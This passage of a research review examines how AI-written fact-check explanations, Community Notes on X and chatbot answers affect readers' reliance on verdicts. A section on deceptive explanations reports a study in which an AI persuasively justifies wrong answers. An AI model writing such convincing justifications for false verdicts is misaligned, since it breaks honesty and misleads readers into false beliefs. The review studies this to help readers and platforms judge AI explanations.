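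Cheah and colleagues used the word-insertion test as the training signal. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, on questions about everyday situations and about the logical relation between sentences. They inserted random words and also opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from close to zero to about 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to about 0.55 for Qwen3. But learning to recognise the insertions that had changed their answers didn't lead the models to mention them in their explanations.

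The researchers then rewarded a model whenever its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. After this training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen3 on random words. For inserted opinions, they report 0.664 and 0.607. They give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair was probably copied by mistake.

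The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but barely to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on inserted opinions, and the same effect did not appear in the reverse direction or with Qwen3. A fact-checking model trained to report the effect of an inserted adverb might therefore still omit the effect of a politician's name.

Another problem is that the researchers determined which insertions mattered before the training, which can change how a model answers. They write in one place that the final scores use the trained model's decisions, and in another that they use the original model's. If they used the original model's decisions, the scores partly measure whether explanations name what influenced the model before training. The researchers warn that some of the gains may come from this mismatch.

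The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence. This avoids false disclosures but could give fact-check readers less information about the claim. The researchers collected no human ratings to show whether the explanations became less useful.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a different kind of training, in which a model learns to explain its behaviour and to propose experiments that would test the explanation. For Eastmere, the model might write that it called the claim false because only three libraries had closed, and that it would answer "True" if six had. An editor could change the number to six and check whether the model's answer changes.

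### Why faithfulness tests disagree

Measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to pick the most faithful explanations a model had written, and the choice of measure often changed which explanations were picked.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one faithfulness test and checked whether they also improved on others. Four of the tests alter the model's written reasoning, such as by inserting a mistake or cutting it short, and measure how the answer changes. Training on one of these improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons, when chance alone might produce about 72. Another kind of test makes the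 model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this kind improved scores on the text-altering tests more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

This is partly because the tests rely on different interpretations of what an explanation means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses this for explanations that highlight or score parts of the input, but the problem is easy to see in a written fact-check. Suppose the model has the two council reports and a reliable magazine article, and either the reports or the article would be enough to show that only three of Eastmere's twelve libraries have closed. The explanation cites only the reports.

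One test keeps only the cited evidence. The model still answers "False", so the explanation passes. Another test removes only the cited evidence. The model again answers "False", this time because of the magazine, so the explanation fails. Both results are correct, because the first test checks whether the cited evidence was enough for the verdict and the second checks whether the verdict depended on it.

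Shanklin and colleagues conclude that developers have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. An editor deciding whether to trust the council reports mainly needs to know that they are enough to support the verdict. If the council later withdrew its reports, the editor would need to know whether the verdict still stood, so the second test would matter more.

### Readers with the evidence one click away

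A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of CLUE's two lead researchers, treats usefulness to people as a separate quality that needs its own tests. In January 2026, Warren and colleagues published a test of how useful CLUE's explanations are to people in *Show me the evidence*.

The test involved 208 English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each saw eight claims from DRUID, with Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts and a figure for the model's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read a conventional explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the uncertainty written with CLUE, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open two evidence passages on the same screen, without the names of the sources.

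Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true, but the participants mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI. The results therefore measure whether people relied on the system at the right times, not how accurately they judged the claims. The row for appropriate choices below, calculated from the published figures, counts choices to use a correct verdict or decline a wrong one.

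| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Made the appropriate choice | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Reported using the evidence (share of decisions) | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Reported using the explanation (share of decisions) | 34% | 61% | 59% |
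| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. Over-reliance (accepting a wrong verdict) was lowest with CLUE's explanations and highest with conventional ones, but this pattern could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

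All but three of the 208 participants opened some of the evidence, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, 10 to 28 percent of people clicked them. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the text had already quoted the important parts. Those who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less.

Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence helped people assess the AI critically. That is plausible and would explain why the group without explanations did just as well. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it.

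The certainty figures may have confused participants. The instructions described them as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct, and three of the eight figures were between 29 and 35 percent. The most likely of three labels must have a probability of at least 33 percent, so 29 percent can't be the probability of the model's preferred verdict. The researchers computed certainty from entropy but don't explain how they turned it into a percentage. One common method divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 100 percent. With this method, a model that gave its verdict 70 percent and one other label 30 percent would appear only 44 percent certain.

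Some of CLUE's explanations also didn't explain the model's level of certainty. For the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, the model answered "True" with 73 percent certainty. The explanation listed three pieces of evidence as reducing certainty, including a brand whose bags contain no plastic, but didn't explain why the model was still fairly sure. Even so, it would probably do more to help a reader notice that the verdict was wrong than the conventional explanation, which argued that most tea bags contain plastic. One participant called some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused".

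### Editing the form and editing the content

Warren and colleagues edited the explanations before showing them to readers. They divided the texts into two or three numbered paragraphs, gave each type a standard opening sentence, and made the explanations of each claim about equally long. These changes made the comparison fairer, since readers might otherwise have preferred one type because it was shorter or easier to read.

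Gong and colleagues had edited differently, removing GPT-4o's outside facts, "Unknown" verdicts and empty sentences, so their readers saw better reasons than the model had given. Warren and colleagues deliberately kept wrong verdicts in the experiment, along with explanations that supported them. They also published all the final texts, which still contain mistakes. One explanation misquotes a claim about background checks for gun buyers, turning 82 percent of gun owners into 18 percent. Participants could therefore see some of the errors that users of a real system would see.

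But one of the edits did change the content: the researchers added the missing information when an explanation didn't discuss the chosen spans or the certainty figure. They call these edits minor, and don't report how many explanations needed them or print the original versions. In CLUE's own tests on DRUID, Qwen2.5-14B's explanations mentioned only 20 to 28 percent of the span pairs in the prompt. If the explanations in this experiment originally omitted as many pairs, the researchers had to add much of what CLUE is supposed to produce.

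## What wrong and undecided checks do to readers

People can over-rely on a fact-check by accepting a wrong verdict or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. Average accuracy combines their results on right and wrong verdicts, so it can rise even while the explanations mislead people about every claim the model gets wrong. Three experiments published between 2023 and 2025 looked at wrong verdicts separately. All three tested explanations from older models, so the figures below are a better guide to how readers behave than to how current systems perform.

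### ChatGPT's explanations and passages from Wikipedia

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people from Prolific judge 20 claims each. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. Half were true, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check.

Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. The third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote using the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations that argued opposite sides. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations in July and August 2023, at temperature zero, and 78 percent of its verdicts were right.

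People who read one explanation judged 74 percent of claims correctly, about the same as the 73 percent for people who read the passages. People with no help got 59 percent right. The explanation was also faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for the passages, which came to nearly 1,900 words.

The results look very different when the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong stand on their own.

| What readers saw | Judged correctly when GPT-3.5 was right | Judged correctly when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
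|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

On the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who read its explanation did 14 points worse than people who read nothing. Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. They often agreed with an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic.

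When readers did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41 percent of these cases). For example, GPT-3.5 was given the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Si and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by showing readers arguments for both sides without a verdict. This raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on the others. Readers had to choose between two arguments, as they did with conflicting content and social explanations, and the wrong one could be just as fluent. For example, Joe Torre ranks fifth in baseball history for wins as a manager, but the explanation supporting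 a false claim that he ranks third also gave his rank as third.

GPT-3.5 was right on 78 percent of the claims, so showing both sides would lower readers' overall accuracy from about 76 to 69 percent. Showing both sides would be better only if the model were right less than 60 percent of the time.

Adding the passages to a single explanation didn't solve the problem either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, and still judged only 43 percent of the wrongly explained claims correctly. Si and colleagues call the combination redundant, but their figures are inconclusive. This group's average, weighted in the same way, would be 77 percent, the highest of the five groups, though with 16 people per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

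### How an average gain can hide a loss

Out of 1,000 claims of this kind, the model would get 780 right and 220 wrong. The table shows how many of these claims readers would judge correctly, given the accuracy that Si and colleagues measured.

| | Claim only | One explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 claims the model gets right | 476 | 679 | +203 |
| 220 claims the model gets wrong | 108 | 77 | −31 |
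| All 1,000 claims | 584 | 756 | +172 |

A platform that measured only the total would see a large improvement but miss that the explanations had reduced readers' correct judgments by more than a quarter on the claims the model got wrong.

The gain and the loss balance at a certain model accuracy, *a*. The explanation adds 0.26 correct judgments for each claim the model gets right and removes 0.14 for each one it gets wrong, so they balance when 0.26*a* = 0.14(1 − *a*), or

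a = 0.14 / (0.26 + 0.14) = 0.35

By this standard, explanations from a model that was right only 35 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, would do no harm on average. That is too easy a test, since most people who want to check a claim can search for it. Compared with the passages, an explanation adds only 0.08 correct judgments when the model is right and removes 0.19 when it is wrong:

a = 0.19 / (0.08 + 0.19) ≈ 0.70

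GPT-3.5's 78 percent accuracy is a little above this, which is why the two groups ended up so close. Without the passages, GPT-3.5 was right on only 59.5 percent of the claims, so its explanations would probably have been worse for readers than a plain search.

A publisher might also think it worse to mislead readers than to fail to help them. If each correct judgment lost to a wrong explanation counts three times as much as one gained from a right explanation, the model has to be right about 88 percent of the time for its explanations to do as well as the passages.

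These thresholds are rough. They assume that readers would react the same way to a much better or much worse model. The 14-point loss also has a margin of error of about 17 points because the groups were small, so the true loss could be twice as large or close to zero.

### Political headlines and "unsure" answers

In that experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations gave a verdict of true or false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) also studied what happens when the model can't decide. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it on social media.

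The main comparison, run in March 2023, is between people who saw only the headlines and people who also always saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave unsure answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false and giving unsure answers on 13. The true headlines were more recent, so ChatGPT was less likely to have been trained on them. In its unsure answers, ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened.

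The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's checks didn't improve it. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw the checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table shows the effect of each type of answer ChatGPT gave, with statistically significant changes in percentage points.

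| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change | +11.1 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | No clear change |
| True, unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The wrong checks made people doubt true news. More surprisingly, the 18 correct checks of false headlines had no clear effect, perhaps because most people who were open to correction already doubted those headlines.

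Another group, who saw checks written by people, scored 18 points higher on discernment than people who saw only headlines. Almost all of this gain came from belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so its checks had little chance to produce the same gain. The human checks opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers tested this group a year or more later. The comparison therefore doesn't show that readers prefer human writing, and a model that reliably recognised true headlines might have done as well.

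The effect of the unsure answers on false headlines is harder to explain. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. Or, since ChatGPT had called 22 of the 40 headlines false, a headline it didn't call false may have looked more credible by comparison. But under either explanation, people should also have believed more of the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, and belief in those didn't clearly change. Only two false headlines got unsure answers, so the cause may be something peculiar to them. The result is a good reason to test undecided verdicts on readers before publishing them, but it doesn't establish that such verdicts generally make people believe false claims. An answer that identifies the conflicting evidence, as CLUE's uncertainty explanations do, might also have a different effect from one that only reports a lack of information.

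DeVerna and colleagues let another group decide whether to see each check. About half of these people opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened few. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. People may have opened checks mostly for headlines they already found believable, so this gap doesn't show that the checks backfired. Still, many of them read that a headline was false and went on believing it, so offering checks on request seems unlikely to correct the people who most need it.

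DeVerna told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the ChatGPT version in the study was "now outdated" and that other models might give different results. A model that can search the web should give far fewer unsure verdicts on recent headlines.

### Deceptive explanations and faulty logic

A wrong label and a wrong argument may harm readers to different degrees. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing honest explanations with deceptive ones, in which an AI justified a wrong answer, and with wrong answers given without explanation. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 23,840 responses from 1,192 people, or 20 from each.

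The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the wrong answers alone, so they added to the harm the wrong answers did. They were also more persuasive than the honest explanations. One guess is that people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their minds when an honest explanation supports it.

Deceptive explanations misled people less when they were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons wouldn't support their conclusions even if true. People found such explanations less credible, so Danry and colleagues recommend teaching logical reasoning and critical thinking.

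Training in logic would help readers catch only some wrong explanations, as two from GPT-3.5 in the study by Si and colleagues show. Prompted to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, GPT-3.5 cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one had visited. A careful reader can see that a proposed mission isn't a visit. The explanation about Joe Torre wrongly says he ranked third, but its reasoning follows from that ranking, so readers can find the mistake only by looking the ranking up. Fluent models can produce many explanations like this.

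### Sources as a remedy

Links to sources make it easier to look things up. Kim and colleagues, whose experiment on self-contradicting explanations was described earlier, also tested such links. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The researchers prepared its responses in summer 2024 with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

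| What the AI gave | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, with agreement on wrong answers falling from 78 to 68 percent. Because sources helped in both cases, they would have helped on average in this experiment however often the AI was right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, so it would help on average only if the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time.

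(The low scores in the last column are partly a result of the questions. The researchers picked ones that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot.)

Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so opening one could expose the error. If a search had returned pages that repeated the mistake, the links would presumably have made the wrong answer more convincing.

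More recent work also supports showing people the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages that a search program had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, participants decided about as well as with the full document, and in less time. The explanation was also quick to use, but participants trusted it too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers. Si and colleagues found very similar results in 2023.

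### Explanations that people find useful

Readers may not notice when an explanation fails to help them. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judge eight news articles before and after seeing an AI's rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating and a written explanation. No real AI was used. The researchers chose the ratings, deliberately making two of the eight wrong, and based the written explanations on human fact-checks.

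With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent, while the journalists' rose only from 88 to 89 percent. Crowdworkers trusted the system more and found it more useful when it gave either kind of explanation than when it gave only a rating.

It is less clear whether the explanations improved accuracy, and the researchers' own accounts differ. The 2024 paper concludes that written explanations helped the crowdworkers, mainly because those who saw them did not score significantly below journalists who saw the same explanations. But only ten journalists saw them, and among people who saw no explanation, crowdworkers did not score significantly below journalists either. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) apparently describes the same experiment but concludes more cautiously that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can lead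 to overconfidence. It reports that typical accuracy was higher with written explanations but also varied more from person to person.

The crowdworkers with AI help did better than either the crowdworkers or the AI alone, which was right on 75 percent of the articles. In Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who read GPT-3.5's explanations scored 74 percent, slightly less than they would have by accepting every verdict. One likely reason for the difference is that Schmitt and colleagues put the wrong ratings on articles that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people could notice the errors more easily. A real model is more likely to make mistakes on articles that are hard for people too.

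### Remedies that cost right answers

Many attempts to reduce over-reliance on AI only make people more sceptical. One such method, cognitive forcing, requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites studies in which methods like this reduced over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. It proposes measuring explanations by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that making explanations better at this requires outside information suited to the subject.

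*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a stronger remedy on 122 questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions but had no significant effect on the other 76. Some participants instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but mostly because they lost the benefit of the AI's correct answers. On the 46 questions, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw the AI's answers, which puts them about 8 points below people with no help.

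Too much scepticism can be a bigger problem than too much trust. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions together with AI systems missed 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right at first. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5 percent of their chances to adopt correct advice. This suggests that a wrong fact-check does the most damage when it agrees with what the reader already believes.

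### Would more accurate models reduce the harm?

None of these experiments compared how well readers catch the errors of weaker and stronger models, so what follows is inference from the older figures.

Better models should mislead fewer people overall. On 1,000 claims like those in the study by Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 would make 220 errors, and readers would accept about 143 of them. A model that was right 95 percent of the time would make 50 errors, so even if readers accepted them all, they would form about a third as many false beliefs from its mistakes.

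Each error from a stronger model would probably be harder to notice, though. Readers of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations relied heavily on contradictions to catch them, and a stronger model should contradict itself less often. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in only 3 of the 12 explanations that GPT-4o-based ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers. Readers also have less reason to stay alert when one check in twenty is wrong than when one in five is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that users of a more accurate system may do better just by following its answers, even if they can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

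Under-reliance also does more harm when the model is more accurate. If readers reacted to the model that is right 95 percent of the time as they did to GPT-3.5, they would accept 87 percent of its right verdicts and reject 35 percent of its wrong ones, and so judge about 84 percent of claims correctly. They would do 11 points better by accepting every verdict. With a very accurate model, warnings that make people doubt every check could therefore do more harm than good, unless they help readers pick out the errors.

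But a model's accuracy varies with the kind of claim. On the health claims that misuse scientific studies, GPT-5's best result with evidence was about 75 percent. If readers reacted to its explanations as they did to GPT-3.5's, that would be just above the 70 percent accuracy at which explanations help readers as much as plain passages do, and Claude Opus 4.7 would be far below it. A platform could therefore use a good model to raise its readers' average accuracy, yet leave them judging claims that misuse studies less accurately than if it had shown them the relevant passages.

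## Explanations already shown to the public: AI-written notes on X and chatbot answers

Language models already write fact-checks that the public reads. On the social network X, they write many of the Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. People also ask chatbots whether claims are true. Volunteer raters have to approve a note before most users see it, but a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked.

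### How a note gets onto X

Volunteers have written Community Notes since 2021, and developers have been able to connect AI writers to the programme since September 2025. According to X's developer documentation, a note must link to a source and can be at most 280 characters, about the length of the two- or three-sentence explanations in the earlier experiments.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the rules for AI writers as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must first pass three automatic checks on 50 notes. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a filter for abuse. For the third check, a small model called ClaimOpinion scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.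 None of these checks tests whether the linked page supports the note.

AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot something like "@grok is this true?" The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500.

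Contributors then rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can see that an AI wrote it. X doesn't just count these votes. Its published algorithm models each rating as

rating = m + g + h + l × s

where m is the average of all ratings, g is how generous the rater usually is, l is the rater's leaning, s is the note's slant and h is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm infers leanings from past ratings, and in practice they correspond closely to left and right.

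Suppose m is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a leaning of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Ninety left-leaning raters mark a note helpful (1) and ten right-leaning raters mark it unhelpful (0). A slant of −0.5 accounts for all hundred ratings, so the helpfulness score is 0 even though 90 percent of raters approved. If 90 percent of the raters on each side had approved, the slant would be 0 and the score 0.4.

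X displays a note if its score passes a threshold, which in effect takes at least ten ratings. According to X's help page, the company's teams can't edit notes.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Software checked the note's length, links and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it.

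GPT-5-mini wrote no note for 29.0 percent of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 6.9 percent because there was too little evidence. Where GPT-4o had printed "Unknown", this system produced no note. The results therefore cover only posts that users had flagged and that the system classified as having enough evidence.

The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

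| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 79.55% | 68.10% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the centre | 89.58% | 76.83% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 73.13% | 67.46% |
| Average length | 35.8 words | 26.9 words |
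| Average number of links | 1.51 | 1.23 |

Raters on all sides liked the AI notes better, yet X displayed fewer of them. The main reason is probably that AI notes tend to come later. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, while an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9 percent of the AI notes and 27.0 percent of the human ones.

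The advantage in ratings is also smaller than it looks, because nearly half of the AI notes were on posts that had no human note. In Li and Bakker's main statistical model, AI notes scored about 10 points higher out of 100 among centrist raters. The gap fell to under 7 points when they accounted for differences between posts. When they included only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 compared with 0.18).

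When AI and human notes on the same post were paired, the AI note had the higher official score in 52.3 percent of pairs. Counting each post equally, instead of each pair, lowered this to 46.4 percent. Either figure's difference from 50 percent could be due to chance. Raters evidently found the AI notes about as helpful as human ones, and perhaps slightly more so.

The AI cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and Snopes in 3.9 percent, compared with 1.6 and 0.7 percent for human writers. It cited posts on X less often, in 4.2 percent of its notes compared with 18.7 percent of the human ones. Raters more often credited the AI with good sources, but its notes were harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with seventh grade for the human ones.

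Raters can also tick reasons for finding a note unhelpful. "Vague" isn't one of the options, but the closest one, "missing key points", was about equally common for AI notes (38 percent) and human notes (39 percent). So was "incorrect", at 24 and 23 percent. The clearest difference was that raters more often said AI notes weren't needed (37 percent, compared with 26 percent for human notes). The system often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them.

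These are judgments of helpfulness, and Li and Bakker didn't check the notes for accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers.

### Why another study found the opposite

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 24 AI accounts that wrote notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of their 31,464 notes, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, human notes did better than the AI notes.

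The two studies compare different sets of notes. R Street, an American think tank, included all human notes, even those on obscure posts that few people would rate, while the AI writers worked only on posts that users had flagged. About 18 percent of the human notes also argued that a post was not misleading, and the AI writers submitted none of these. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because it uses the same posts, but it covers only one AI writer, and others may be better.

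R Street also found that "note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes. One note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not where the person was.

AI notes have since become much more common. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes. By June, Community Writer, software from X's own company, SpaceXAI, that uses versions of Grok, wrote 52 percent of the notes on display. X's teams can't edit a note, and any habitual mistake by the software could appear under thousands of posts unless raters notice it.

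### Rejecting a vague note doesn't improve it

Gong and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's vague sentences by hand before showing them to readers, but raters on X normally judge a note as it stands. Suppose an AI writes under the post about Eastmere's libraries, "This claim lacks important context." Raters can mark the note unhelpful and tick "missing key points", but they can't add that nine of the twelve libraries are still open. If enough of them reject the note, or too few rate it, readers see no correction unless someone else writes one.

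This kind of filtering improves what the public sees without improving what the model writes. It also kept about 87 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes from ever being displayed on X. Raters had rejected only about 1 percent, and they never reached a verdict on the other undisplayed notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one.

R Street classed 71.5 percent of AI notes, or about 22,500, as still needing more ratings, but by its own count only 7,040 of these had attracted too few. A filter had blocked the others because their early ratings split along political lines. Some of those notes may have been specific, accurate and well sourced, but the system can't distinguish a good explanation that half of the raters dislike from a bad one.

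Filtering also takes time. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI notes that X displayed took a median of 7.4 hours to appear. *Needs More Ratings* cites earlier research in which notes appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. Contributors can see notes before the public does. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests that contained a false claim, which spread as a screenshot before enough people had rated the note.

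Notes are normally only accepted or rejected, but there are now two exceptions. The Community Writer monitors ratings, deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, and may write a new version one hour and three hours after the first. It submits the new version only if it differs meaningfully from the old one. The model rewrites the note itself, and raters' reactions only help determine when it tries again.

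The other exception, Collaborative Notes, comes closer to editing. X introduced these notes in February 2026. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words, and the system decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May, on 10,600 posts.

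The system most often adopted suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Notes generally became more helpful as the system revised them, though not with every version. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with the largest gains in helpfulness. That finding comes from only 285 revisions, because most versions lacked either an adopted suggestion or enough ratings to compare.

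Even so, X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than ordinary notes by people or AI. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as one of the main obstacles. The notes also tended to cover posts that had no other notes, and these posts may have been harder to correct or less interesting to raters. An editor can publish a vague explanation as soon as it is repaired, but an improved Collaborative Note still needs enough raters to agree before X displays it.

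### How chatbots handled foreign propaganda

Nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, so the user has to catch any mistakes. But people often believe a wrong verdict when the explanation is convincing.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access.

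NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it met three conditions:

- It opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false assumption in the question.
- It analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text.
- It reached the right conclusion.

By this standard, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time, and roughly 45 of the 180 answers were wrong or muddled. One story they debunked came from Kremlin-aligned outlets, which blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots answered that it hadn't.

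The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries usually debunked the false stories, Microsoft Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

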